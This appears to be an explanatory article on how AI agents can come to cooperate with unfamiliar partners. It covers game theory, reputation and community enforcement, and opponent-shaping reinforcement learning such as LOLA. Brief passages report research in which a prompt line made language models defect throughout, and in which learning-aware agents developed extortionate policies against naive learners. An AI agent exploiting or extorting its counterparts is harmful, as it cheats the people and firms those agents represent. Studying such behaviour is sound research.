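# Cooperation and reciprocity between AI agents and partners they do not know

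## What does it mean for an AI agent to cooperate with a stranger?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task for a person or a firm by acting on its own, which can include sending messages, calling other programs and sometimes spending money. Increasingly, the other party is also a program, working for someone else. Cooperation between the two means much the same thing as it does between people: one party gives something up so that another gains. Economists, biologists and game theorists have long asked why anyone does this for a partner they may never meet again, and machine-learning researchers now ask the same question about programs.

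A purchasing agent might need a data file from a seller it has never dealt with. Under x402, an open standard by which programs pay for web services in cryptocurrency, the agent requests the file, receives a price, signs a payment and sends the request again. The seller's software does the work, an intermediary submits the payment to a blockchain, and the seller releases the file only after the payment has gone through. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A402*, point out that both sides run a risk, because the seller works before the payment is final and can keep the file once it has been paid. In the seven months after its launch in May 2025, x402 carried more than 100 million payments worth about $24 million, an average of roughly 25 cents, which is too little to go to court over.

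Larger purchases can follow the same order. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a laptop sale in which the buyer's agent finds the merchant's agent, the two verify each other's identity, the buyer's agent pays, and the merchant's agent then starts delivery. Verifying the merchant's identity does not establish that the laptop will arrive. According to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales*, more than half of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 6% would let one buy on its own.

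Engineers can try to remove the risk from the deal. *TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes holding the money in escrow until the seller's agent produces evidence that it did the work. To the extent that such safeguards work, the buyer doesn't have to rely on the seller's honesty. Without them, the buyer's agent depends on the seller's agent doing something that costs the seller and benefits the buyer.

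### Where an agent's conduct comes from

The agents discussed here are learned agents, programs whose behavior comes from training, and they come in two kinds. One is the reinforcement-learning policy, a function that takes what the agent observes and returns an action. It starts out more or less random. The agent plays a game many times, receiving a numerical reward each time, and the training algorithm adjusts the function so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. Whether the agent becomes generous or ruthless depends on the reward and on the partners it trained with. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), for instance, training against a varied pool of simple strategies produced agents that adapt to a partner during the game.

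The other kind of agent is built on a language model. Developers pretrain the model on a large body of text, fine-tune it on demonstrations of good answers, and then optimise it against people's preferences or some other reward signal. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, compared models at these three stages and found that later training changes how much they cooperate, so their disposition to cooperate does not come from the pretraining text alone. The agent's conduct also depends on its prompt, the written instructions it receives when someone puts it to work. When Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, added the sentence "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" to a neutral prompt, all five models switched to defecting more or less throughout.

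The two kinds of agent overlap, since the final stage of training a language model is often reinforcement learning. But for a reinforcement-learning policy, the game's payoffs are usually the reward, and the designer builds the agent for that game. A language model reads the payoffs as part of a text, and how much they affect its choices depends on everything it has learned before. This helps experimenters, because a model only needs a description of each new game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) could therefore test the same models on many games and sets of rules. But it is harder to interpret a language model's cooperation. A game is a dilemma only if its payoffs include everything that matters to the player, which is why Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points. A model that cooperates without that instruction may have misread the game, or it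 may be following some other aim.

### The prisoner's dilemma as a gift

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents each hold a dataset that the other one needs. Each can send a carefully cleaned copy (cooperate) or a worthless one (defect), and each must choose before seeing what the other has sent. Tewolde and colleagues use these payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first and its partner's second:

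| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defecting is therefore better whatever the partner does, which makes it a dominant strategy. If both agents reason this way and defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome from which neither agent gains by changing its own choice alone.

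The four payoffs in the table above are those of a donation game with 1 point added to each. In a donation game, a player who cooperates gives up c points so that its partner gains b points, with b larger than c, and a player who defects does nothing. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) sets out the payoffs: b − c when both give, −c for a lone giver, b for a player who only receives, and 0 when nobody gives. With c = 1 and b = 2, these are 1, −1, 2 and 0. If each player also starts with 1 point whatever happens, they become 2, 0, 3 and 1, as in the table. Sending the clean dataset therefore takes 1 point from an agent and gives its partner 2.

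A prisoner's dilemma reduces to a gift in this way only if what a player gives up by cooperating, c, is the same whatever the partner does. This property is usually called "equal gains from switching" (*Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, 2024). In the table, switching to defection always gains 1. In the version that Pal and colleagues treat as standard, a lone defector gets 5, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting in that game gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so no single c describes it.

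In the donation form, every gift adds b − c = 1 to the players' combined payoff, which is 2 with no gifts, 3 with one and 4 with two. A researcher can therefore convert earnings directly into a rate of cooperation, as *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) does. The gain from cooperation shrinks as c approaches b. If b stays at 2 and c rises to 1.9, each player earns only 0.1 more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. When c equals b, that gain is zero, and no strategy can make cooperation worthwhile, however much of the past it remembers. How far b must exceed c for cooperation to last depends on how often partners meet and what they can find out about each other.

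When agents meet at random, those that always cooperate score lower than those that always defect. Suppose six agents always cooperate, five always defect, and each plays every other agent once. A cooperator meets five cooperators and five defectors and averages 1 point. A defector meets six cooperators and four defectors and averages 2.2. The gap of 1.2 equals the cost c plus b/10, which is added because a cooperator cannot be its own partner. Changing the mix of the eleven agents does not close the gap, which is still 1.2 with ten cooperators and one defector.

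A sale for money fits this picture only loosely, because the payment just transfers value from the buyer to the seller, and all the new value comes from the delivery. Suppose a file costs the seller 1 to produce, is worth 3 to the buyer and sells for 2. An honest deal leaves each of them 1 better off. If the seller takes the money and sends nothing, the seller gains 2 and the buyer loses 2, so the temptation to cheat is the same as in the table.

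Two further games recur in the research. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides whether to contribute to a common pool, which is then multiplied by some factor and split equally among everyone, including those who contributed nothing. In the version of Tewolde and colleagues, there are three players with 1 point each, and the pool grows by half. Each contributed point returns 0.5 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.5 and the other two gain 1 between them, the same two-to-one ratio as in the dataset swap. If all three contribute, they end with 1.5 each. If none do, they keep 1 each, and if only one holds back, that free rider ends with 2. Unlike in the dataset swap, a player who stops contributing in response to a free rider also hurts the other contributor.

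The trust game is closer to the purchase in which one side pays first. An investor decides how much money to give a trustee, the money multiplies, and the trustee decides whether to share the proceeds. In one variant from Tewolde and colleagues, the investor has already committed $1 and can add $4, and the trustee's business multiplies the total by four. If the investor adds the $4 and the trustee shares, each gets $10. If the trustee keeps everything, it has $20 and the investor has nothing. An investor that holds back the $4 is guaranteed at least $4. Only the trustee faces temptation in the strict sense here, because an investor that is sure the trustee will share does best by investing. It refuses only because it expects a selfish trustee to keep everything.

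### Temptation and coordination

Agents can also fail each other when neither gains by it. Suppose the two agents with the datasets must settle on a file format, and each gets 2 if they pick the same one and 0 if they do not. Once they match, neither gains by switching, so the only difficulty in this pure coordination problem is guessing what the other will pick. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the word miscoordination for failures between agents that share a goal, and conflict for failures to cooperate between agents whose goals differ. It expects miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. These improvements may not help in a dilemma, since a better reasoner may just see sooner that defection dominates.

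*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) places such situations on a scale from games in which the parties' interests coincide completely to games in which one party's gain is always the other's loss. Mixed-motive games, including the prisoner's dilemma, lie in between. Small changes in the payoffs can move a game along the scale. For example, if the lone defector's payoff in the table above is cut from 3 to 1, an agent gets less by cheating a cooperator than by cooperating with it, but it still gets 0 if it cooperates alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together or each settle for a hare that they can catch alone.

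Let p be the chance that the partner cooperates. In the stag hunt, cooperating yields 2p on average and defecting yields 1, so an agent should cooperate if it thinks p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating also yields 2p, but defecting yields 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, which is better by 1 at every value of p. Evidence that a partner is likely to cooperate can therefore be enough reason to cooperate in a stag hunt, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent certain of its partner's cooperation still gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. For cooperation to be the better choice there, it must affect something beyond the result of that round.

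### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

An agent's reasons to cooperate with a stranger depend on how unfamiliar the partner is. A stranger here means a partner that the agent has no shared history with and did not train with, which leaves much else open. Suppose the two agents from earlier, A and B, were instead completely familiar to each other. They swapped datasets yesterday and will do so again next week, a public log shows every exchange, and both run on the same model with the same instructions. Agent A then has several independent reasons to send a clean copy, each of which depends on a different part of the setting.

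If yesterday's swap had not happened but everything else were the same, A would have no favour to return and no slight to answer. It therefore could not choose its opening move by direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how that partner has treated you. A would also have no first-hand evidence that B returns good conduct. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the partner's last move, avoids this problem by cooperating in the first round, but that is a convention, since an equally simple strategy could open by defecting.

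Suppose instead that A and B have their history and B shuts down tonight. A still has ample evidence of B's good conduct, but B can no longer respond to what A does. If B were running next week, it could answer a worthless dataset with another, leaving A with 1 point instead of 2. Since B won't be, A can send a worthless dataset today, gain a point, and lose nothing to B later. Pal and colleagues use the common phrase "shadow of the future" for the incentive to cooperate that comes from possible later rounds. The incentive's strength depends on the continuation probability, δ, which is the chance that another round follows the present one. (Pal and colleagues state the chance w that the game ends, so δ = 1 − w.) When δ = 0, the game is the single round shown in the table.

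A log of past conduct can give agents some reason to cooperate even if they will never meet again. If agent A's future partners can read how it treated agent B, A may lose their cooperation by cheating B. Treating a partner according to how it has treated others is called indirect reciprocity. It depends on reputation, which is information about past conduct that reaches agents who did not witness it. Without the log, A may have no reason to treat B fairly, even if A will be in the market for a long time. Goenka and colleagues describe the "cold start" of a newcomer, which has no past transactions to show that it is reliable. In a market that keeps records, the newcomer still has good reason to behave well, because its record begins with its first deal.

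Sharing a model is a more unusual reason to cooperate, since it would hold even with no past or future interactions and no log. If A and B are copies of a program that always gives the same answer to the same input, they will either both cooperate and get 2 each or both defect and get 1 each. Philosophers disagree about whether A should reason this way. Anyone who treats B's choice as already fixed will still find defection better by 1. If B comes from an unknown developer, A cannot use this argument, nor can it predict B's choice from what it knows of B's training. The argument is also weaker for language models, because they normally choose their output with some randomness and two copies may answer differently.

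Experiments combine these conditions in different ways, which affects how their results should be interpreted. Liu and colleagues had copies of one model play each other for 200 rounds and told them that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. Those partners have no shared history at the start, but they run on the same model and expect many more rounds. Tewolde and colleagues used cross-play, which pairs an agent with partners from other models, developers or training runs. In one condition, the agent gets a new partner every round and can see that partner's recent record. The purchasing agent in the 25-cent data file example has never dealt with the seller and doesn't know how the seller's software was developed. Whether anything restrains the seller depends on the chance of repeat business and on whether anyone keeps a record that future buyers will read.

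## When can cooperation between strangers last, in theory?

In the earlier example of eleven agents, defectors led by 1.2 points, but 0.2 of that came from the group being small. In a large population where a share x of the agents cooperate and partners meet at random, a cooperator receives b from a share x of its partners and loses c every time, so it averages bx − c. A defector receives the same amount and loses nothing, so it averages bx. The defector is therefore ahead by c for any x, which is 1 point when b = 2 and c = 1.

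Cooperation can last only if cooperators receive more gifts than defectors do. That can happen because partners meet again, because they know each other's records, or because cooperators tend to meet one another. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, derived a threshold for each case from a small payoff table. In each case, a probability must exceed c/b, the cost of a gift divided by its benefit. This ratio is 1/2 in the running example.

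### Meeting the same partner again

Suppose two agents repeat the dataset swap, and after every round there is a chance δ of another. Both follow a strategy called grim trigger, which means they cooperate until the partner defects and then defect in every later round. T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (3 in the table), R is the payoff for mutual cooperation (2), and P is the payoff for mutual defection (1).

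The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so an agent that keeps cooperating expects R/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that defects now gets T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. In any donation game, T − R equals c and T − P equals b, so the threshold is c/b. At δ = 0.9, the agents expect to play ten rounds, and cooperation yields 20 points against 12 for defecting at once. At δ = 0.3, cooperation yields about 2.9 points against 3.4 for defecting at once.

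The threat is credible because once both agents are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone. Milder retaliation can fail where permanent retaliation works. If the agents went back to cooperating after a single round of mutual defection, a defector would gain 1 point now and lose only 1 point in the next round, so with these payoffs the threat would be too weak at any δ below 1. Tit-for-tat also forgives, but it resumes cooperation only after the partner does. Nowak finds that it can withstand permanent defection at the same threshold, c/b, and argues that no cooperative strategy can do so where tit-for-tat cannot.

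Impatience lowers δ just as a short future does. If the game continues with probability 0.9, but the agent values a point in the next round at only 0.8 of a point now, the effective δ is 0.72. A known end date is worse, because both agents defect in the last round, when there is no future cooperation to lose. Defecting in the round before then has no further consequences either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, prove that in a donation game with a known number of rounds, universal defection is the only equilibrium that survives this reasoning, even if every agent can see the full history.

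### A record that the next partner can read

Now suppose that an agent meets a new partner every time and knows that partner's record with probability q. Suppose also that most agents are discriminators, which help everyone except those they know to be defectors. Discriminators always help each other, so each earns b − c = 1 per encounter. A lone defector among them gets help only from partners that do not recognise it, so it earns b(1 − q) = 2(1 − q). The discriminators do better if b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c/b. In the running example, an agent must know the records of more than half its partners.

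Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, reached this condition in a fuller model and showed that it is not sufficient. Their agents all start with a good record, so a defector profits until others can see its first refusal. A defector that can return under a new name gets this advantage again. Discriminators can hold out against defectors only if the average number of rounds also exceeds (bq + c)/(bq − c). In each round, an agent either has the chance to give or is a possible receiver. With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 3 rounds if agents know every record (q = 1), 5 if q is 0.75 and 11 if q is 0.6. It grows without limit as q falls toward 1/2.

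When agents' actions are recorded, they don't need to meet the same partner again, but they still need future partners who will read the record. Zhu and colleagues consider a game with a complete public record in which agents alternate between giving and receiving. A giver gives up c now and receives b in the next round, so giving is worthwhile only if δb ≥ c. This is the same threshold as in repeated play, although no two agents meet twice. The threshold also holds if each receiver truthfully announces what the giver did, because other agents can then act on the announcement.

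Agents find it harder to know enough of each other's records as the population grows. In one set of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, about ten randomly chosen agents witnessed each encounter, so a much smaller share of the agents saw each one in a larger population. Averaged over many generations, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. They were less common in the larger populations even though agents there had just as many encounters each and the helper gave up only a tenth of what the recipient gained.

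### Meeting one's own type

Cooperators can also come out ahead with no shared future and no record, if they meet each other often enough. Let r be the chance that an agent meets its own type for some reason beyond random meeting. With the remaining chance, 1 − r, it meets a random member of the population. The average payoffs are then

cooperator: r(b − c) + (1 − r)(bx − c)

defector: (1 − r)bx

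Cooperators earn rb − c more than defectors, so they do better if r > c/b. With b = 2 and c = 1, defectors lead by 1 when r = 0, the two types tie at r = 1/2, and cooperators lead by 0.2 at r = 0.6. The share x cancels out here too. Biologists call the condition r > c/b Hamilton's rule when r measures how closely two animals are related.

Unlike the other two thresholds, this one concerns the choice of which program to run or copy. Assortment makes agents that always cooperate earn more than agents that always defect, but a cooperator that meets another cooperator could still gain a point by defecting in that encounter, and nothing would punish it. The cooperators' advantage also depends on defectors being unable to pass for cooperators, because r falls if they can.

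A fixed network is one source of assortment, because agents deal only with their neighbours and successful agents spread to neighbouring positions. Nowak gives the condition for cooperation as b/c > k in a large network where every agent has k neighbours and earnings only slightly affect which agents spread. If b/c = 2, the condition fails when each agent has three neighbours.

### Punishment that spreads without records

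Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that strangers can deter defection even if they keep no records, cannot recognise one another and know only their own experience. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, describes the strategy. Every agent cooperates until it sees a defection in one of its own encounters, and from then on it defects against everyone. A cheated partner therefore defects against its next partner, who does the same to the one after, and defection spreads through the population until it reaches the original defector.

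A group of four shows how this deters. The agents pair off at random each round, and one of them defects and carries on defecting. Count only the points above the 1 that mutual defection yields. In the first round the defector gains 2 and its partner turns. In the next round, the two meet again with probability 1/3, gain nothing, and leave the other pair cooperating. With probability 2/3 they meet the two remaining cooperators, the original defector gains 2 again, and then everyone has turned. If v is what the defector can expect from the second round on, then v = (2/3) × 2 + (1/3)δv, so v = 4/(3 − δ). Cooperating throughout yields 1/(1 − δ). The deterrent works if

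1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2 + 4δ/(3 − δ),

which requires δ of at least about 0.69. With only two agents the strategy is ordinary grim trigger and the threshold is 1/2. With six, the same calculation gives about 0.74. In a larger population the defector meets more cooperators before the damage comes back to it, so deterrence requires more patience.

A larger population also makes it harder to ensure that cheated agents are willing to pass the punishment on. An agent that sees a defection in the first round can infer that few others have started defecting. If it keeps cooperating, it slows the spread of defection and has more cooperators left to benefit from. Kandori's proof therefore requires that an agent lose enough by cooperating with a defector to outweigh this motive, and Pei notes that the loss has to become implausibly large as the population grows.

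Ellison solved the problem in 1994 by making the punishment milder. In Pei's account, all agents see the same random number after every round, and if it is high enough, everyone returns to cooperation. These resets weaken the deterrent, but they also give a cheated agent less reason to keep cooperating to slow the spread of defection. Ellison sets their frequency so that an agent is exactly indifferent between cooperating and being the first to defect. Once someone else has defected, one more defector affects future play less, so a cheated agent prefers to defect. This works for any prisoner's dilemma and any finite population if the agents are patient enough.

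Ellison then showed that the random number is unnecessary. Agents can treat rounds 1, 101, 201 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 102, 202 and so on as another, and keep any punishment within the game where the defection happened. Because rounds of the same game are far apart, agents give less weight to its future, which softens the punishment much as amnesties do.

Zhu and colleagues appear to contradict this. They state that universal defection is the only equilibrium when nobody outside an encounter learns what happened in it. The results probably differ because Zhu and colleagues forbid any pair to meet twice. An endless game then requires an infinite population, in which spreading defection never gets back to the agent that started it. Kandori and Ellison both assume a finite population.

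Noise damages cooperation more than population size does. Under Kandori's strategy, a single accidental defection eventually ends cooperation everywhere. Ellison's amnesties let a population recover from rare, independent mistakes, but permanent defectors are a harder problem, because an agent that suspects many of the others will always defect may have no reason to start cooperating again after an amnesty.

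Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, calculate how much noise cooperation between strangers can withstand. In their model, a deal succeeds with probability p if both agents cooperate and always fails if either defects. Later partners can see an agent's past successes and failures, but not who was to blame for the failures. Let g be the gain from defecting against a cooperator, divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Cooperation then requires p ≥ 4g/(1 + g)².

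In the running example, g = 1, so cooperation requires p = 1 and any noise rules it out. If b is 3 instead of 2, g falls to 1/2 and cooperation can last with nearly one failure in nine. With one failure in twenty, the population can achieve at most about 88% of the gain from full cooperation. These limits apply to equilibria in which two partners never settle for mutual defection when cooperating would be an equilibrium between them and leave both better off. Other equilibria might do better.

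The same noise does less harm between two agents that deal only with each other, because a failure cannot make either of them defect against an innocent third party. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that community enforcement is best suited to low-stakes dealings, meaning those where the temptation to defect is small relative to the value of cooperating. A 25-cent sale isn't automatically low-stakes in this sense.

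Pei shows that the contagion strategy fails in a game where buyers decide whether to trust sellers and sellers decide whether to make an effort. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cheated agent gains a point by defecting against its next partner, but a cheated buyer gains nothing by refusing to trust the next seller if it believes that seller to be honest.

Deb and González-Díaz (2019) proved that large, patient communities can still cooperate in such games if punishment is delayed. In Pei's outline of their construction, cheated buyers keep trusting sellers until a fixed date, by which time they expect so many others to have stopped that continuing to trust is pointless. Sellers then supply poor quality for a long, scheduled period, after which good quality returns permanently. It is hard to see how buyers and sellers that have never met would settle on such a timetable.

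### Why refusing a defector must not hurt the refuser

Where records exist, agents need a rule for judging them. Nowak and Sigmund studied image scoring, a rule that raises an agent's score when it helps and lowers it when it refuses, no matter who the partner was. An agent that refuses to help a known defector therefore damages its own record.

Suppose agents take turns giving and receiving, each agent's record shows only its last act as a giver, and another round is certain. An agent meets a partner it knows is a defector. Refusing to help saves 1 point, but with probability q the agent's next partner will know of the refusal and refuse in turn, for an average loss of 2q points. If q exceeds 1/2, the agent therefore does better by helping the defector. Yet this is the same condition under which records were supposed to sustain cooperation. If every agent follows this reasoning, defectors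 receive as much help as anyone else, and defecting is advantageous again. Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, likewise found that image-scoring strategies, though the most successful in earlier simulations, were not in the interest of the individuals using them.

The problem with image scoring appears only when someone makes a mistake, because until then a population of discriminators has no bad records to react to. After one accidental refusal, the next partner refuses the agent that erred, gets a bad record for it, and may be refused in turn. According to *A tale of two defectors*, indirect reciprocity cannot be based on image scoring when such errors occur, but it is evolutionarily stable if agents use standing instead.

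Under a standing rule, an agent loses its good standing only by refusing to help a partner in good standing. In the example above, the agent now does better by refusing the defector, because it keeps its 1 point and loses nothing later. An agent that loses its good standing by refusing a partner by accident can regain it by helping the next partner in good standing.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa generalised this idea with a family of norms called the "leading eight". Under all eight, an agent gets a good record for helping a good partner and a bad record for refusing one, and an agent with a good record keeps it when it refuses a bad partner. The norms differ on three other cases: a good agent that helps a bad partner, a bad agent that helps a bad partner, and a bad agent that refuses one. Each case can be judged good or bad, which makes eight combinations.

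Some of these norms also deal with second-order free riders, agents that cooperate but leave punishing defectors to others. Agents that help everyone are one example. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, they spread by chance among the discriminators, and defectors then took over. Under a norm that counts helping a defector as bad, these agents get a bad record too.

Such norms require more information than image scoring. Anyone reading an agent's log must know not only whether it helped or refused, but also its partner's standing at the time, which depends on the partner's own earlier dealings. Tewolde and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether records should include this much history, and that simpler rules seem to describe human behaviour better. Observers must also agree about who is in good standing, or a refusal that one considers justified will look like defection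 to another.

### Universal defection remains an equilibrium

Passing a threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If every agent always defects, a single agent that starts to cooperate with a long-term partner loses 1 point and gets nothing back. The same is true under community enforcement, because no other agent would reward it. With records, it loses a point on every defector that it fails to recognise. Zhu and colleagues note that universal defection remains an equilibrium even with public gossip, since agents can ignore what they hear. Assortment is the exception because, when r > c/b, cooperators earn more than defectors at every value of x, including when cooperators are very rare, so a population of defectors is not stable.

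Repeated play also allows partial cooperation. Two agents could cooperate only in every other round and threaten permanent defection if either departs from the pattern. They would average about 1.5 points a round instead of 2, and neither could gain by deviating as long as δ is at least about 0.71. Some enforceable contracts can exclude the worse outcomes, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, but repetition and reputation cannot.

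The outcome a population reaches depends partly on its starting mix of strategies. In a population of tit-for-tat players and permanent defectors, with b = 2 and c = 1, Nowak's payoffs imply that tit-for-tat earns more only if its share exceeds (1 − δ)/δ, which is two thirds of the population at δ = 0.6, one third at 0.75 and one ninth at 0.9. The same thresholds apply to discriminators in his simple model of reputation, with q in place of δ. Even when partners are very likely to meet again, a lone cooperator among defectors earns less than they do.

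## How do agents trained by reinforcement learning come to reciprocate?

Tit-for-tat can compete with other strategies once enough agents play it, but a reinforcement-learning agent starts with more or less random play and has to find such a strategy by trial and error. Two agents that learn this way at the same time usually end up defecting. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) credits Sandholm and Crites with first demonstrating this in 1996. Their agents used Q-learning, so each estimated the reward that each action leads to and mostly chose the action with the highest estimate. When two of these agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they converged on mutual defection.

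### Why independent learners stop cooperating

A small example shows what goes wrong. Agents A and B repeat the dataset swap for so long that the first round hardly matters. B's policy is a single number y, its probability of cooperating in any round. A's policy has two numbers: p is its probability of cooperating after B has cooperated, and q is its probability of cooperating after B has defected. A therefore cooperates in a share py + q(1 − y) of all rounds. Each agent's average payoff is 1, plus 2 times its partner's rate of cooperation, minus its own rate:

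V_A = 1 + 2y − [py + q(1 − y)]

V_B = 1 + 2[py + q(1 − y)] − y

A common way to train such agents is the policy gradient. Each agent calculates how its payoff would change with small changes to its own parameters, then adjusts them slightly in the direction that raises its payoff. The slope of A's payoff is −y in p and −(1 − y) in q. Neither is ever positive, so A cooperates less and less. The slope of B's payoff is 2(p − q) − 1, so B gains by cooperating only if A responds strongly enough, with p exceeding q by more than 1/2, which is again the ratio c/b.

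If p, q and y all start at 1/2 and each step is 0.1 times the slope, B stops cooperating after six updates and A after seven. By then A would still return a cooperative move about 34% of the time, but that is not often enough to make cooperating worthwhile for B.

A's calculation treats y as fixed, but B is learning too, and whether y rises or falls depends on p and q. If A made the gap between p and q large enough, B would start to cooperate more and A would benefit. A's slope has no term for this effect. An independent learner like B would still learn to cooperate with a partner that already played tit-for-tat, but neither agent has a reason to become such a partner.

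*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies independent learners in a game where cooperating takes more than a single choice. Two agents move around a grid collecting apples, and each can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other after two hits. Firing earns no reward. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often if apples grew back slowly or removed rivals stayed out longer, and less often where apples were plentiful. When the researchers played the aggressive policies against the peaceful ones, the scores formed a prisoner's dilemma.

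Language models also drift toward greedy play. In every environment reported in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), ordinary multi-agent training lowered average rewards to the level of greedy play. However, Duque and colleagues mention later work by Bertrand and others in which Q-learning agents that trained against themselves and started with optimistic estimates learned to cooperate.

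### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, put the missing term back. Their method, LOLA, has an agent maximise the payoff it would get after its partner's next learning step. If θ1 and θ2 stand for the two agents' parameters (the numbers that define their policies), an independent learner maximises V1(θ1, θ2), and a LOLA agent maximises

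V1(θ1, θ2 + η∇V2),

where ∇V2 is the slope of the partner's payoff in the partner's own parameters and η is the size of the step that the agent expects its partner to take. For small steps, this adds one term to the agent's usual slope. The term multiplies how much the agent gains when its partner's parameters move by how much the agent can influence that movement.

In the example, A's payoff rises by 2 − (p − q) for each unit of y, which is 2 at the start. B's next step is proportional to 2(p − q) − 1, so raising p increases that step at a rate of 2 and raising q reduces it at the same rate. The extra term is therefore +4η for p and −4η for q. With η = 0.25, A's first update looks like this:

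| | Slope in p | Slope in q | New p | New q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent learner** | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| **LOLA agent** | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The LOLA agent has become more likely to return cooperation and less likely to forgive defection, a first step towards tit-for-tat. After three updates, the gap between p and q is 0.59. B then starts to cooperate more, although it still updates only to increase its own payoff, and after 18 updates it cooperates in every round. By then, A has begun to return B's cooperation less often, and once the gap drops below 1/2, B cooperates less again.

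Foerster and colleagues let both agents use LOLA and gave each policy five parameters, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Their payoffs are 3 points lower than those in the dataset swap. After adding 3 points to match, LOLA agents paired with each other averaged 1.94 points a round over 50 training runs, and paired independent learners averaged 1.02. They classed 81% of the LOLA results and 20.8% of the independent learners' results as tit-for-tat. The second figure is hard to reconcile with earnings so close to those from constant defection, and probably includes policies that resemble tit-for-tat but produce little cooperation.

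Switching to LOLA also raised an agent's score against both kinds of partner, from 1.01 points to 1.72 against an independent learner and from 1.46 to 1.96 against a LOLA agent. A more elaborate version, which assumes that the partner uses LOLA too, scored lower against a LOLA agent than plain LOLA did.

### Two weaknesses, and a role for extortion

An agent needs its partner's parameters to compute the extra term, and a stranger is unlikely to share them. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating them from the partner's moves in the Coin Game, in which two agents pick up red and blue coins. An agent earns a point for any coin it takes and loses 2 points whenever its partner takes a coin of the agent's colour. Independent learners took coins of either colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% of the time when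 they had to estimate them.

LOLA's other weakness is that each agent assumes its partner is an independent learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to steer the other without having to adapt itself. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) explains that both agents then act in expectation of a response that does not come, and can leave a stable outcome that neither had reason to leave. According to *LOQA* (2024), Stable Opponent Shaping blends LOLA with a more cautious rule that has better convergence guarantees, while COLA tries to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent.

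*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for the partner's parameters. The agent plays a long series of games against one partner, which updates its policy between games. The agent can look back over the whole series, and its reward is the total across all the games. It can therefore learn by trial and error how its behavior changes the partner's learning, without knowing the partner's learning rule.

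Learners usually average over a batch of parallel games before they update, so a single move in one game only slightly affects what the partner learns. Meulemans and colleagues correct for this by crediting each move with the later rewards from the entire batch. When they left this correction out, the same kind of network ended up defecting.

They also suggest why such agents cooperate at all, starting with extortion. Suppose that, in the example above, A keeps using LOLA and B remains an independent learner. With the same settings, learning settles at p = 1/2, q = 0 and y = 3/4. A averages 2.125 points, more than it would get from mutual cooperation, and B averages 1, the same as it would get from mutual defection. B has learned to cooperate most of the time with a partner that returns only half of its cooperation. Press and Dyson described strategies of this kind in 2012 and called them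 extortion.

Learning-aware agents that Meulemans and colleagues trained against independent learners developed extortionate policies. When two of these extortionists then learned by playing each other, both became cooperative. In the example, an extortionist must keep the gap between p and q above 1/2 to make its victim cooperate. If both agents keep the gap that large, each earns more by cooperating more, which may explain the change.

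Groups of only learning-aware agents, however, stayed in mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues argue that these agents could not watch anyone learn, and so could not find out that reciprocating changes a partner's behaviour. Groups that also included shortsighted agents did reach cooperation, even when every agent began by always defecting. On this account, reciprocity is worth learning only when some partners are shortsighted.

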